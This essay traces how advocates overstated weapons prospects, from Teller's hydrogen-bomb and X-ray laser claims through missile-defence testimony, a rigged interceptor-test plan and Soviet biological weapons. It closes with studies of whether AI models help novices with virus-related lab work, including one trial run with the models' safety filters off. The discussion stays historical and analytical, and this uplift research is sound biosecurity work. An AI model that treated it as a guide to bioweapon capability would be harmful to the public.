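Teller had been optimistic about the Super since the war. In October 1944 he reported to Washington that it would probably become feasible soon after the first atomic bomb, and that about a hundred scientists and technicians could do the work. In April 1946 he and others met at Los Alamos to review the design. Their report concluded that a Super could probably be built and would work, and that simple modifications would resolve any doubts that proved justified. It acknowledged that only a full test could provide definite proof.

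Some colleagues already distrusted this confidence. Before the meeting the physicist Philip Morrison urged Serber to attend, because the work so far had been "ingenious but uncritical". Serber went, but Oppenheimer, Fermi and Hans Bethe, the wartime head of the theoretical division at Los Alamos, did not. A year later Fermi told the advisory committee that the project needed a theorist of Teller's ability "but with a high degree of pessimism" about such weapons.

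In 1950, after Truman's decision, Stanislaw Ulam, a mathematician at Los Alamos, checked part of the design on his own initiative, without a high-speed computer. He and his colleague Cornelius Everett found that the 1946 calculations were wrong and that the bomb would need far more tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen, than Teller's group had thought. That summer Ulam and Fermi found that even if the reaction started, it would probably die out. In November the commission's new chairman, Gordon Dean, warned Congress that a single hydrogen bomb might cost as much as 100 or 150 ordinary ones.

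Bethe made the sharpest accusation in *Comments on The History of the H-Bomb*, an article he wrote in 1954 and published in 1982. He wrote that people at Los Alamos blamed Teller for leading the laboratory and the country into an adventurous programme when he "must have known" that the calculations behind it were far from complete. Bethe did not blame Teller for the mistakes in the calculations, since nobody then had computers fast enough to do them properly.

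"Must have known" is an inference, and the same article contains reasons to doubt that Teller concealed anything. By Bethe's account, the theoretical division repeatedly reported that full calculations would have to wait for faster computers, so colleagues knew the calculations were incomplete. Truman's advisers had told him that success was not certain. Bethe was also not neutral. He admitted to writing in some anger, and Ulam's results had pleased him because he hoped the bomb would prove impossible.

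Teller's behaviour suggests that he believed what he said. In September 1947 he wrote what Bethe called "a most pessimistic report" on another hydrogen bomb design, which he had invented himself. In August 1949, before the news of the Soviet test, he put the Super last on his list of topics for a weapons meeting. That October he appealed to colleagues far more urgently, but he still allowed for failure, since he wanted the laboratory either to build the bomb or to be able to say with reasonable confidence that it was not feasible. Someone who had knowingly oversold the design would also have been less surprised by Ulam's bad results, which, Ulam recalled, once drove Teller to tears.

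Teller looks more like a salesman after the design failed. In the autumn of 1950 he told the advisory committee that better data might rescue it, and Fermi replied that better data would probably confirm the bad news. According to Bethe, Teller plainly knew of no solution, yet he wanted the laboratory essentially at his disposal for another year or more. Even this may have been stubborn hope, and he did not claim to have an answer, but he was asking for more resources after most of his evidence was gone. His critics made similar complaints decades later, when he promoted missile defence.

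The campaign had even less evidence for its claims about the Soviet Union. Lawrence and Alvarez told Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, that the Soviets might be ahead. They pointed out that a leading Soviet physicist was an expert on light elements, and that a country behind in atomic bombs had a strong reason to try for a Super. John Manley, associate director of Los Alamos, told his staff the same week that they knew almost nothing about Soviet work and should stop assuming any timetable for it. The Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb in 1955, three years after the Americans tested theirs. Lawrence and Alvarez apparently exaggerated the threat, but they said that for the first time in their lives they feared losing a war, and nothing suggests they were pretending.

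Early in 1951 Ulam brought Teller a new idea, which Teller combined with his own work. By April they had a design on paper for a different kind of hydrogen bomb that removed many of the old obstacles. Bethe found it about as surprising as the discovery of fission had been in 1939. By Teller's account, Oppenheimer supported it warmly at a meeting in June. Oppenheimer later told the security board that the 1951 programme was "technically so sweet that you could not argue about that" (quoted in Polenberg's edition of the hearing, *In the Matter of J. Robert Oppenheimer*, 2002). The first test took place in November 1952. Teller had been right that a hydrogen bomb was possible, but wrong about the design he had asked the government to build.

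The two sides then disagreed about whether the bomb could have come sooner. Teller presented the 1951 idea as a natural outgrowth of earlier work, which implied that a bigger effort would have produced it earlier. He told the security board that Oppenheimer's moral support in 1945 might have led to the bomb about four years sooner. Bethe answered that the idea was an unpredictable inspiration, and that an earlier bomb would also have needed better atomic bombs and faster computers. Galison and Bernstein note the irony that Teller's opponents praised his genius to defend Oppenheimer, while Teller played it down. Oppenheimer conceded that with good ideas in 1945, and the will to pursue them, the United States might have had the bomb by 1947 or 1948.

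### Moral objection and technical doubt

Critics took Oppenheimer's moral opposition as a reason to distrust his technical advice. The security board, as quoted in Time, worried that his convictions were "not necessarily a reflection of technical judgment". When the Atomic Energy Commission ruled against him in June 1954, Commissioner Thomas Murray wrote that events had proved Oppenheimer's technical reasons wrong. But the bomb that worked depended on the 1951 idea, so its success does not refute doubts about the earlier design. The committee's forecast came true, because by March 1954 the United States had a hydrogen bomb that an aircraft could carry. Bethe thought the members had been luckier than they knew, and their doubts about the old design more justified than they had realised.

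Part of the confusion came from the word "feasible." Norris Bradbury, who succeeded Oppenheimer at Los Alamos, had called it a "weasel word" in 1945 because it could mean anything from a laboratory experiment to a finished weapon. A physicist who told Strauss in 1950 that the Super was not feasible might have meant that the current design would fail, that any design would fail, or that building one would mean giving up too many other bombs. There was good evidence for only the first and third claims.

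Oppenheimer's own testimony added to the confusion. He told the board that the committee had objected because it disliked the weapon, not because the bomb couldn't be made. Yet Bethe quotes him as also testifying that the committee "would never have opposed the development" if the 1951 design had been available in 1949. A better design should not have made the weapon acceptable if it was evil in any light.

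The two statements are compatible if the committee was weighing dangers against benefits. A country loses less by giving up a weapon that might not work than one that certainly would, and the doubt also made it easier to hope that the Soviet Union would not build one either. On this reading, the members' technical doubts affected their moral conclusion, and Oppenheimer was wrong to suggest that they hadn't. This is the best support for the accusation against him, but it concerns why he opposed the bomb and does not show that he misstated its feasibility.

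Bethe was more successful at separating whether a hydrogen bomb could be built from whether it should be, even though he joined the work in the summer of 1950 hoping to prove it impossible. Teller told the FBI that Oppenheimer had sent Bethe to Los Alamos to find out whether the bomb was feasible, which Bethe denied. When Bethe saw the new design in 1951, he endorsed it completely and worked on it. Three years later he still called the hydrogen bomb a calamity.

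## Overselling missile defence and the X-ray laser

In 1962 Bethe said an effective defence against nuclear missiles was hopeless. American generals disagreed. Over the next three decades, critics accused the promoters of missile defence of exaggerating what it could do and misreporting what their own advisers thought of it.

### Misreporting confidential advice

In September 1967 Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, announced that the United States would build a "light" anti-missile system against China. He had long opposed any such system, but President Johnson was under growing pressure to build one. Part of the pressure came from Defense Department leaks about a second Soviet anti-missile system, which later turned out to be an anti-aircraft system. In the same speech McNamara argued against a heavier system aimed at the Soviet Union. He named seven men who had served as presidential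 science adviser or as the Pentagon's director of research, and said all had recommended against it. *Advising or Legitimizing*, a critical history of scientific advice in Washington, points out that six of the seven had also opposed the light system. By leaving this out, McNamara was paltering, which means misleading people with true statements.

President Nixon kept most of the system, renamed it Safeguard and moved its missile sites away from the suburbs, where residents had objected to them. Its main task was now to protect American missile silos from a Soviet surprise attack. Bethe and several former presidential science advisers had told a Senate subcommittee that even Chinese missiles could easily get through such a defence. Many opponents also feared an arms race, but they emphasised the technical objections because they expected these to persuade more members of Congress.

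Senator J. W. Fulbright asked for the names of independent scientists who supported deploying Safeguard, and the administration supplied eight. The subcommittee invited four. One declined, calling his own opinions "dangerously unqualified", and the other three, including Teller, backed the decision without trying to rebut the technical objections. Gordon MacDonald's support was so limited that the chairman, Albert Gore, compared his conclusions to those of a witness who had just testified against the system. MacDonald sat on the President's Science Advisory Committee. Almost all its other members thought the deployment was senseless, but the administration had asked them to keep their views confidential.

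In March 1969 David Packard, the deputy defense secretary, told Fulbright that he had talked to scientists outside the Pentagon, and named the Stanford physicist Wolfgang Panofsky. Two days later Panofsky testified that he and Packard had met by accident at an airport and talked for about half an hour, and that he thought Nixon's decision unwise. The list Packard had promised of the others included the President's committee, which officials had consulted three days after Nixon announced the decision, and the Defense Science Board, which they had not consulted during the review.

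John Foster, the Pentagon's director of research, gave the most serious misdescription in June 1970, when he was asking for money to expand Safeguard. He told the senators that he had asked a group of scientists, including opponents of the system, to put politics aside and judge only whether the equipment would work. He said they had concluded in their report that it would "do the job". The senators asked to see the report, but it was confidential. Foster had named two members of the group, though, Marvin Goldberger and Sidney Drell, and both wrote to Gore to deny that the report supported Foster. Goldberger then testified that Safeguard was "spherically senseless", meaning that it made no sense from any angle.

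The Defense Department then had little reason to keep the report secret and released it in July. The panel believed that a more cost-effective defence of the silos was possible, and it had not agreed on whether Safeguard would stop a Chinese attack. Foster could have argued that a system may do a job even if a cheaper one would do it better. But he had left out the panel's main reservation and given the impression that the critics had changed their minds. He may have believed his own summary. He was the only one of McNamara's seven who had not opposed the 1967 system, and someone planning a deception would hardly have named two people who could expose it.

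Secrecy let officials choose which advisers Congress heard and summarise the other advisers' views as they liked. This stopped working once the officials named people whom senators could call as witnesses.

### Teller's letters and Woodruff's corrections

By the early 1980s the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, which Teller had helped to found, was working on a far more ambitious defence, the X-ray laser. It would consist of a nuclear bomb surrounded by thin rods. When the bomb exploded, its radiation would make each rod emit a narrow beam of X-rays just before the blast destroyed it, and each beam could hit a different missile thousands of kilometres away. An underground nuclear test in 1980 had suggested that the principle worked. In March 1983 President Reagan called for a system that could destroy missiles before they reached American soil. The X-ray laser became part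 of the programme that followed, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), or "Star Wars".

Roy Woodruff, the laboratory's associate director in charge of the work, later accused Teller and his colleague Lowell Wood of making "overly optimistic and technically incorrect statements" to policymakers. A congressman asked the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, to look into the accusation. GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1988) sets out the letters in order.

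On 22 December 1983, after a successful test, Teller wrote to George Keyworth, Reagan's science adviser. He said that three measured factors were in "essentially quantitative agreement" with predictions, and that the X-ray laser was ready for engineering. Six days later Woodruff drafted a correction. He wanted to call the agreement "qualitative", which implied a weaker grasp of the physics, and to say that the laser was not ready for engineering because the laboratory still had to do critical experiments before anyone could judge whether a weapon was feasible.

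Roger Batzel, the laboratory's director, said he preferred that Woodruff not send the letter. He told the auditors that Keyworth would not misread Teller's letter, because Keyworth was a physicist who had been briefed on the programme and knew Teller to be a "technical optimist". Teller argued in his defence that the basic scientific question was whether an X-ray laser could work at all. Since the test had answered it, he regarded the remaining work as engineering. Bradbury had called "feasible" a weasel word because of this same ambiguity.

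On 28 December 1984 Teller wrote to Paul Nitze, an arms control negotiator, and Robert McFarlane, the national security adviser, about a newer and much brighter X-ray laser design called Super-Excalibur. He told Nitze that one module "the size of an executive desk" could potentially shoot down the entire Soviet land-based missile force, if the missiles were launched into the module's field of view. Researchers had begun experiments on some possible components, but nobody had tested the concept in a nuclear explosion.

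Woodruff drafted a second correction, this time to Nitze. He said that even the original design, Excalibur, would not reach its brightness goal that century at current funding. With about $150 million a year it might reach that goal sooner, but a full weapon would take more years and several billion dollars. He called a weapon like the one Teller had described "not impossible, but very unlikely."

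Batzel preferred that Woodruff not send this letter either. He said that nothing in Teller's letters broke the laws of physics and that they contained many qualifiers. He did not dispute Woodruff's technical comments, but he did not want Woodruff asking Nitze for money outside the normal budget process. He suggested that Woodruff make his point in person. Woodruff briefed Nitze for about two hours but left nothing in writing. Woodruff resigned his post in October 1985.

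| Recipient | What Teller or Wood claimed | What Woodruff got to the recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Keyworth | The laser was ready for engineering | A memorandum and a brief meeting, within eight weeks |
| Nitze | One desk-sized module might destroy the whole Soviet land-based force | A two-hour briefing |
| McFarlane | Super-Excalibur might be possible "in principle" within a few years, with luck | Nothing |
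| William Casey, director of the CIA | The laser could have many separately aimed beams | Nothing |

Batzel trusted Keyworth to discount Teller's optimism because Keyworth was a physicist, but neither Nitze nor McFarlane was one. Teller did qualify his claims, but readers can easily skip "in principle" and "potentially" when the rest of the sentence describes the end of the Soviet missile threat. Both terms could also describe a chance of one in two or one in a thousand. Woodruff's "very unlikely" would have made the odds clearer, but no document containing it reached the people who had received Teller's claim.

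Even Woodruff's caveats got weaker as he passed the claim on. Early in February 1985 he circulated a draft inside the laboratory warning that it was "much too early to sell this as anything more than a concept". The letter he sent to the Department of Energy a few days later said more mildly that the physics of Super-Excalibur might prove more difficult. A week after that, he included the Super-Excalibur brightness goal in a presentation to senators. He may have added warnings aloud, as the auditors did not try to establish what anyone had said in meetings. But an official who relied on the documents would have learned more about the goal than about Woodruff's doubts.

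### What the audit could show

The auditors compared Teller and Wood's statements to officials with those of the laboratory's managers. They found that the managers, including Woodruff, had made claims similar to most of those Woodruff objected to. In his January 1984 memorandum to Keyworth and others, Woodruff described two of Teller's three factors as being in "excellent quantitative agreement" with predictions, which was stronger than Teller's phrase. The managers had also given dates for Excalibur that broadly supported Teller's, though they assumed more money than the programme received. George Miller, Woodruff's deputy, had described the separately aimed beams in similar words a few weeks before Wood did.

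The auditors also asked laboratory scientists who knew the programme whether the disputed statements were accurate, and found no general agreement. Most of those who gave an opinion on Super-Excalibur thought that achieving it within a few years was "conceivable or not impossible", especially with considerable support. This hardly vindicates Teller, because Woodruff had also called the weapon "not impossible" but very unlikely.

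The managers' statements support Teller least on his most dramatic claim, about Super-Excalibur. They began to mention its brightness goal in presentations and documents only after his December 1984 letters, so they seem to have followed his lead. The auditors found no record of the managers giving a date for reaching it. The auditors did not search the records for anything like the desk-sized module, because the idea was still mostly theoretical. Batzel told a House committee in 1986 that no data supported the module, although he later told the auditors that no data refuted it either.

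The auditors also compared Teller's statements with those of the laboratory's managers without checking whether the managers were correct. They could therefore show that Teller had said much the same as his laboratory, but not that either was right. The laboratory was seeking money for the weapon, so its managers' statements were not a neutral standard. Because of secrecy, the public version replaced the actual dates with phrases such as "in the foreseeable future", and readers cannot tell how closely the estimates matched.

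The Department of Energy had already commissioned two inquiries of its own, one by George Dacey and one by John Foster, a former director of Livermore who had misdescribed the Safeguard report in 1970. The inquiries found that Teller and Wood were optimistic but had presented their views as their own, not the laboratory's. Foster reported that the officials they had briefed did not feel misled. This is some evidence in their favour, although few officials would volunteer that a famous physicist had misled them. Dacey thought Batzel had acted within his authority, but that the record would have been more complete with more of Woodruff's views in writing.

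In 1989 Representative Pete Stark called the audit "inaccurate, misleading, and biased" and asked GAO to retract it. GAO refused. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* (1989) quotes its reply that some of the scientists might since have changed their opinions, but that the auditors had "accurately reported what we were told at the time". The article also says that GAO stood by its conclusion that Teller's letters had not been unwarranted when he wrote them. This went further than the audit and omitted the qualifier in its appendix that the auditors did not determine whether either side's information was correct.

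None of this shows that Teller privately doubted what he wrote. His letters were confidential, and no private statement has turned up in which he was less optimistic. He had been just as hopeful about the Super in the 1940s, so he was most likely sincere but wrong. The case against Batzel is different because he accepted Woodruff's technical comments but still preferred that officials not receive them in writing. That left the more optimistic account on file, though he made no false claim about feasibility in doing so.

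### What the tests and the physicists found

By 1985 the laboratory had reason to doubt some of its own measurements. The laser pulse interacted strongly with the instrument that measured it, so scientists could not be sure how powerful the beam had been. In April 1985 Wood had briefed Casey using test results that the laboratory later found to be incorrect. This looks like an honest error, because the programme's leader said that the laboratory had believed the figures at the time. GAO's *SDI Program* (1986), an earlier review, found that laboratory officials presented results to the SDI office in June 1985 and returned in July with revised ones. That correction quickly reached the office paying for the research, but Woodruff could not get a meeting with Casey.

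None of the critics whom the auditors interviewed for that review doubted that the X-ray laser had produced a beam, but they disagreed about how bright it was and what it could be used for. The Department of Energy still argued for speeding up the work, saying that a Soviet X-ray laser would threaten American defences and that only research could show how serious the danger was. The department could make this argument without evidence that the Soviets were close to building one.

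The American Physical Society, the main professional body for physicists in the United States, had meanwhile set up a panel to assess lasers and particle beams as defensive weapons. *Report to the APS of the Study Group on Science and Technology* (Bloembergen, Patel, Avizonis et al., 1987) concluded that an X-ray laser driven by a nuclear explosion had worked, but that nobody had proved it could be militarily useful and many of the physical concepts still needed validation. The panel estimated that it would take a decade or more of intensive research to learn enough to decide whether laser and particle-beam weapons could be effective. Its findings put the X-ray laser at roughly the stage Woodruff had described in his first unsent letter.

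Supporters of SDI attacked the study. Physics Today (1987) reports that Frederick Seitz, who chaired SDI's scientific advisory committee, said the study's errors always made the programme's goals look further away. Wood said some of the physicists involved had opposed SDI or privately expressed deep reservations about it. Gregory Canavan of Los Alamos, whose critique Wood was using, disowned the remarks about politics and said the panel's mathematics was at fault.

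One of the errors Canavan caught had come from the SDI office. The panel's draft had given the correct power for chemical lasers, another candidate weapon, but the office changed the figure during a classification review. It relented after Aviation Week printed the true figure of more than a megawatt. The panel then corrected the chapter but forgot to correct the summary, which still said "exceeding 200 kilowatt". The summary therefore put chemical lasers about 100 times below the minimum power needed, when they were closer to 20 times below it. Secrecy had made an SDI technology look worse than it was, and the error remained in the part of the report that most people would read.

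Later X-ray laser tests revealed further problems. The government cut the budget sharply in 1988, and the programme ended in 1992 without producing a weapon. The laboratory's timetables assumed funding that it never received, so this outcome does not prove them wrong. But Teller had told Keyworth in 1983 that only engineering remained, and in 1987 the physicists' panel was still asking for basic concepts to be validated.

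### The plan to deceive Moscow

In another part of the missile defence effort, officials did plan an outright deception. In 1983 and 1984 the Army ran four tests of the Homing Overlay Experiment, an interceptor designed to destroy a warhead by colliding with it above the atmosphere. Earlier interceptors had carried nuclear explosives because they were not accurate enough to hit a warhead directly. The first three tests failed, but on 10 June 1984 the fourth interceptor struck a dummy warhead over the Pacific.

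Nine years later the New York Times reported that officials had rigged the fourth test. According to the Los Angeles Times summary, *Congress, Soviets Fooled on ‘Star Wars,’ Paper Says*, four former Reagan administration officials said that the deception was aimed at the Kremlin, but that the false information also reached Congress and helped persuade it to spend more. One military officer said that the programme "wasn't designed to deceive Congress" and that others had used it improperly.

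GAO's *Ballistic Missile Defense* (1994) confirmed that a deception plan had existed, but rejected the claim that it had produced the 1984 success. The Army had fitted the target with explosives that would go off if the interceptor passed close by, so that a near miss would look like a hit. Stars and Stripes' *Star wars tests allegedly rigged to deceive soviets* (1994) quotes the GAO report as saying the aim was to influence Soviet views of American missile defence, arms control talks and Soviet spending on countermeasures. The plan covered the first two tests, but both interceptors missed by too much for the deception to work, and officials dropped it before the third.

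The auditors concluded that the interceptor's infrared sensor had guided it to the fourth target and that the collision had destroyed the target. Some of the deception hardware was still on board but had not interfered. The project had made the target easier for the sensor to detect and had not told Congress. The auditors thought the change to the target was reasonable because engineers were unsure how well the sensor would perform. They also found that the Army and the Defense Department had not misrepresented the test. Senator David Pryor, who had asked for the investigation, still considered the change part of a pattern of deception.

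The evidence supports the auditors on the collision. But hitting an unusually visible target is weaker evidence that the interceptor could find a real warhead, and members of Congress could not take that into account if they did not know how visible the target was. The Defense Department had also not told them about the earlier plan. If an interceptor had passed close enough in 1983, Congress would have seen the same false hit as the Soviets, and officials would have had to let members believe it or tell them the secret.

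In 1992, congressional investigators accused SDI officials of publicly exaggerating the results of four of seven key flight experiments. According to Aviation Week (1992), the officials disputed most of the allegations.

In 2007, the historical office of the Army's missile defence command published an account of the 1984 test, *The Homing Overlay Experiment*, in The Eagle. The article correctly reports that investigators found no rigging. It explains that the target carried a radar beacon for tracking from the ground, and that the interceptor had no receiver for the beacon's signal. It does not mention the explosives on the earlier targets or the steps that made the fourth target easier to see.

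## Promises and deceptions about biological weapons

In 1971 the Soviet leadership secretly approved a huge expansion of its biological weapons programme, a few months before it signed a treaty banning such weapons. The chemist Yuri Ovchinnikov had helped convince the leadership that molecular biology would produce new biological weapons. While he was making his case, an American double agent was telling Soviet intelligence, falsely, that the United States still had a secret programme of its own.

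### Ovchinnikov's proposal

The Soviet programme began in about 1928 but was stagnating by the late 1960s. Many senior officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary, and Igor Domaradskij, one of its scientists, recalled that the military command considered ending it. Soviet biology was also weak. The agronomist Trofim Lysenko had won Stalin's backing with doctored data, and until 1964 the state banned teaching ordinary genetics. Few Soviet microbiologists in the early 1970s understood molecular biology.

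Ovchinnikov did understand it. He became a full member of the Academy of Sciences in 1970, at about 36, and soon afterwards one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) gives the fullest account of what he did next. It draws on interviews that Zilinskas and Milton Leitenberg held with former weapons scientists for their 2012 history of the programme. In 1970 or early 1971 Ovchinnikov reportedly wrote to the Central Committee that the new biology could solve the problems that had held back biological weapons. He called this vital to national defence, and said it would need large state resources for many years.

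Nobody outside the Russian archives has seen this memorandum. The account of it comes from Vladimir Pasechnik, the first scientist to defect from the programme, who had not read it and was repeating what friends in the Academy had told him. They said that Ovchinnikov had modelled it on a physicist's 1938 letter urging Stalin to build nuclear weapons. That date is hard to believe, since fission was discovered only in December of that year, so the story had probably become garbled in the retelling.

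Several of the scientists interviewed said Ovchinnikov had no personal interest in the weapons. They thought he wanted political power, and money to hand out to researchers he favoured. In a story that Zilinskas repeats but does not vouch for, Ovchinnikov said that nobody on the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs. "But offer one weapon," he added, "and you'll get full support."

Even if Ovchinnikov said this, it shows only why he offered the leaders a weapon. He could have wanted the money for biology and also believed the weapons would work. His timing is more revealing, because he wrote before the American experiments of 1972 and 1973 that founded genetic engineering, so he was promising weapons from a technique that did not yet exist. Without the text, nobody can tell whether he presented this as a gamble or a certainty. There is no record of him expressing doubt in private.

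The advocates' claims about the United States are more suspicious. The programme's chief military sponsor was General Yefim Smirnov, who had run it since the 1950s and had to win over officers who wanted to close it. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably told these officers that the United States had only pretended to give up biological weapons and had moved the work to companies and universities. The KGB told all the weapons scientists much the same at compulsory briefings. Soviet military intelligence also habitually exaggerated American strength, which helped generals get money for the weapons they wanted.

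Zilinskas argues that the heads of Soviet intelligence must have known the briefings exaggerated the threat, because they saw the raw reports. If so, the exaggeration was deliberate. But some of those reports came from the American double agent, so the intelligence chiefs may have believed what they told the scientists.

### What the programme delivered

Ovchinnikov received his funding. A secret decree in 1971 gave priority to the military uses of biotechnology, and another in 1974 promoted biotechnology in medicine, farming and industry. Leitenberg (2014) told Congress in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the expanded programme had 40 to 50 facilities. At least seven or eight were reserve factories, which together could have started making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of an order.

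The new weapons were slower to appear. Soviet scientists altered some microbes in the laboratory to make them more useful to the military, and by 1990 they had tested 13 agents and their delivery systems. But according to Leitenberg, the stockpiles that year still consisted of strains that had not been genetically modified. The delivery systems also could not reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska. After almost twenty years, the programme had shown that Ovchinnikov's idea was scientifically sound but had not put its results into the arsenal.

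### The American double agent

From 1965 the FBI and the US Army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American research on chemical and biological weapons. President Nixon ended the offensive biological programme in November 1969, but the people running the operation then sent messages through a double agent saying that the programme was continuing in secret. The rest of the government did not know. The National Security Council and the CIA found out early in 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. Leitenberg calls the scheme "incomprehensibly foolish".

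Raymond Garthoff, a historian and former CIA analyst, argued that the deception may have backfired. In *Polyakov's Run* (2000), he named one channel as Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence general secretly working for the Americans. Ramsay, in *Cold War Stories*, quotes a report of a Princeton conference at which Garthoff mentioned another, a US Army sergeant whom the FBI had used as bait for a Soviet naval attaché in 1959. Garthoff thought this operation too might have spurred the Soviets to make deadlier weapons.

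The false messages arrived between late 1969 and mid-1971, when Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were seeking support, so they could have influenced the Soviet decision to violate the treaty. There is little other evidence that they did. Central Committee papers from 1986 to 1992 never mention the messages, but this proves little because the papers begin fifteen years after the decision. Soviet intelligence never located the supposed American programme. After interviewing former Soviet officials and scientists, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the decision.

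He had been less dismissive two years earlier. He and Zilinskas wrote in their book that false beliefs about the United States "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax (quoted in Bangor Daily News, 2012). Both statements could be true if the deception influenced how much anthrax the Soviets made but not whether they broke the treaty.

The Soviets had other reasons for suspicion. Garthoff found an index entry for an August 1967 decree that called for Soviet preparations to match the American programme, which was real at the time. In 1972 the Soviet health minister toured a former American weapons site that was becoming a cancer laboratory, and complained that the visit was superficial. In 1970 an American army journal published an article speculating about weapons that would harm only certain ethnic groups. In the Soviet Union such an article would almost always have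 meant that the government approved of the idea, and Soviet officers probably read it that way.

So the double agent most likely confirmed what many Soviet officials already suspected. That could still have mattered, because Smirnov's opponents could point to Nixon's announcement as evidence that biological weapons were useless, and a secret report that the announcement was a lie would have undermined that argument. Soviet officials who wanted a real programme could use the threat the Americans had invented to justify one.

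An honest warning can have the same effect. Theodor Rosebury, who had worked in the American wartime programme, published an article and a book about biological warfare soon after the war. Some Soviet weapons scientists told Leitenberg and Zilinskas that these publications were the main reason their government strengthened its programme in the 1950s.

### Defectors, officials and bioterrorism

After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried more about terrorists and smaller states, and they relied heavily on defectors for information. A defector has reason to exaggerate, because alarming information makes him more valuable. Pasechnik had exposed a real programme that Moscow denied having. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of the programme's civilian branch, described Soviet plans to put biological weapons on intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg found no evidence that the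 Soviets ever had such a warhead. Alibek may have believed what he said, since Soviet secrecy kept even senior managers from knowing much outside their own work.

An Iraqi engineer codenamed Curveball is a much clearer case. He told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons, and Colin Powell, the US secretary of state, presented the claim to the United Nations in February 2003. Investigators found no such factories after the invasion. In 2011 Curveball told the Guardian that he had made the story up to help bring down Saddam Hussein. He said he was proud of it, so the admission was hardly against his own interest, but it fits what the investigators found.

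In a 2005 study for the US Army War College, Leitenberg similarly accused American officials of deliberately exaggerating the risk of bioterrorism. Officials certainly gained from the fear, because it brought large budgets for biodefence. But the anthrax letters of 2001 had killed five people, and an official who had lived through them could easily have overestimated the danger in good faith.

Kathleen Vogel's *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* (2013) and Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) put more of the blame on a misunderstanding of how laboratories work. Both argue that threat assessments count equipment and published recipes but neglect tacit knowledge, the hands-on skill that people learn by practice and struggle to write down. Their case rests largely on past failures. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to use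 anthrax and botulinum toxin in the early 1990s caused no known deaths. It then turned to sarin, a chemical weapon, and killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995.

Exaggerating how easy these weapons are to make can also attract people who would not otherwise have tried. In 1999 Ayman al-Zawahiri, later the leader of al-Qaeda, wrote to a colleague that they had become aware of biological weapons only because their enemies kept saying how easily the weapons could be made. Al-Qaeda then set up a small programme, but as far as anyone knows it never produced a usable weapon, so the task was harder than those enemies had said.

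The main reply to the sceptics is that biology has become much cheaper and easier since the 1990s. Sequencing a human genome cost about $100 million in 2001 and less than $1,000 twenty years later, and firms now sell ready-made DNA that researchers once had to make themselves. A group with Aum's budget could buy far more today. But this answers only part of the sceptics' argument, because cheaper materials do not give a group the skill to use them.

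Others dispute how much skill an attacker would need. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish basic techniques, which they say a beginner can learn in weeks, from the judgement needed to diagnose an unfamiliar failure, which takes years. They argue that the simplest misuse requires only the basics. Their employer, SecureBio, works on preventing biological attacks, but readers can check much of their evidence, such as the thousands of students who enter a genetic engineering contest each year. However, those students usually have teachers, which a terrorist might lack.

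*Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) warns that treating tacit knowledge as a barrier to biological weapons gives a false sense of security. It cites a Norwegian extremist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His case shows that a determined person can learn difficult practical work, but living organisms are harder to control than chemical reactions.

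### Testing whether AI helps novices

Both sides argued from a few historical cases until researchers began to test novices directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial from the summer of 2025 in which 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks like those involved in building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers used a harmless virus that cannot reproduce by itself. They randomly assigned 76 people to use only the internet and 77 to use leading AI models as well, with the models' safety filters turned off. The scientists who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

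Five people in the internet group completed all three core tasks, compared with four in the AI group. With so few successes, the trial could not rule out a moderate benefit from AI. The AI group did better on most individual tasks, most clearly at growing cells, where 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group. Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from slightly less likely to 2.6 times as likely.

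The trial's participants got a fully equipped laboratory and all their materials free, and about 94% still failed, so cost did not stop them. However, they had eight weeks, much less time than a committed group would have.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* lists the Frontier Model Forum, a body set up by AI companies, among the trial's funders. A finding that AI gives novices little benefit suits those companies, but the researchers had registered their main measure in advance. Their advisers included Vogel, who had long argued that others overrated the threat.

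In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the outcome. The group included biosecurity experts, virologists and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions.

| | Completing all core tasks, internet only | Completing all core tasks, with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
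| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all 77 | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists knew the most about the work but overestimated novices by the widest margin, although there were only 17 of them. They had little to gain by exaggerating, since the trial would soon show their error. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. If experts can overestimate novices this much in a survey, an alarming estimate given to a government is weak evidence that the expert meant to mislead.

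A researcher who helped run the trial writes in METR (2026) that the result led several people to lower their estimates of the risk somewhat. AI models had been outscoring biologists on written tests, and many people had expected this to carry over to the laboratory. AI did help novices on computer-based tasks. Zhang (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, found that novices with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet, and beat experts on three of the four tests that had expert scores.

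Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reports more worrying results from Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that AI made non-experts almost five times as likely to write a workable plan for recreating a virus, and that novices could succeed at difficult laboratory tasks. Writing a plan is easier than carrying it out, which may explain part of the difference from the 2025 trial.

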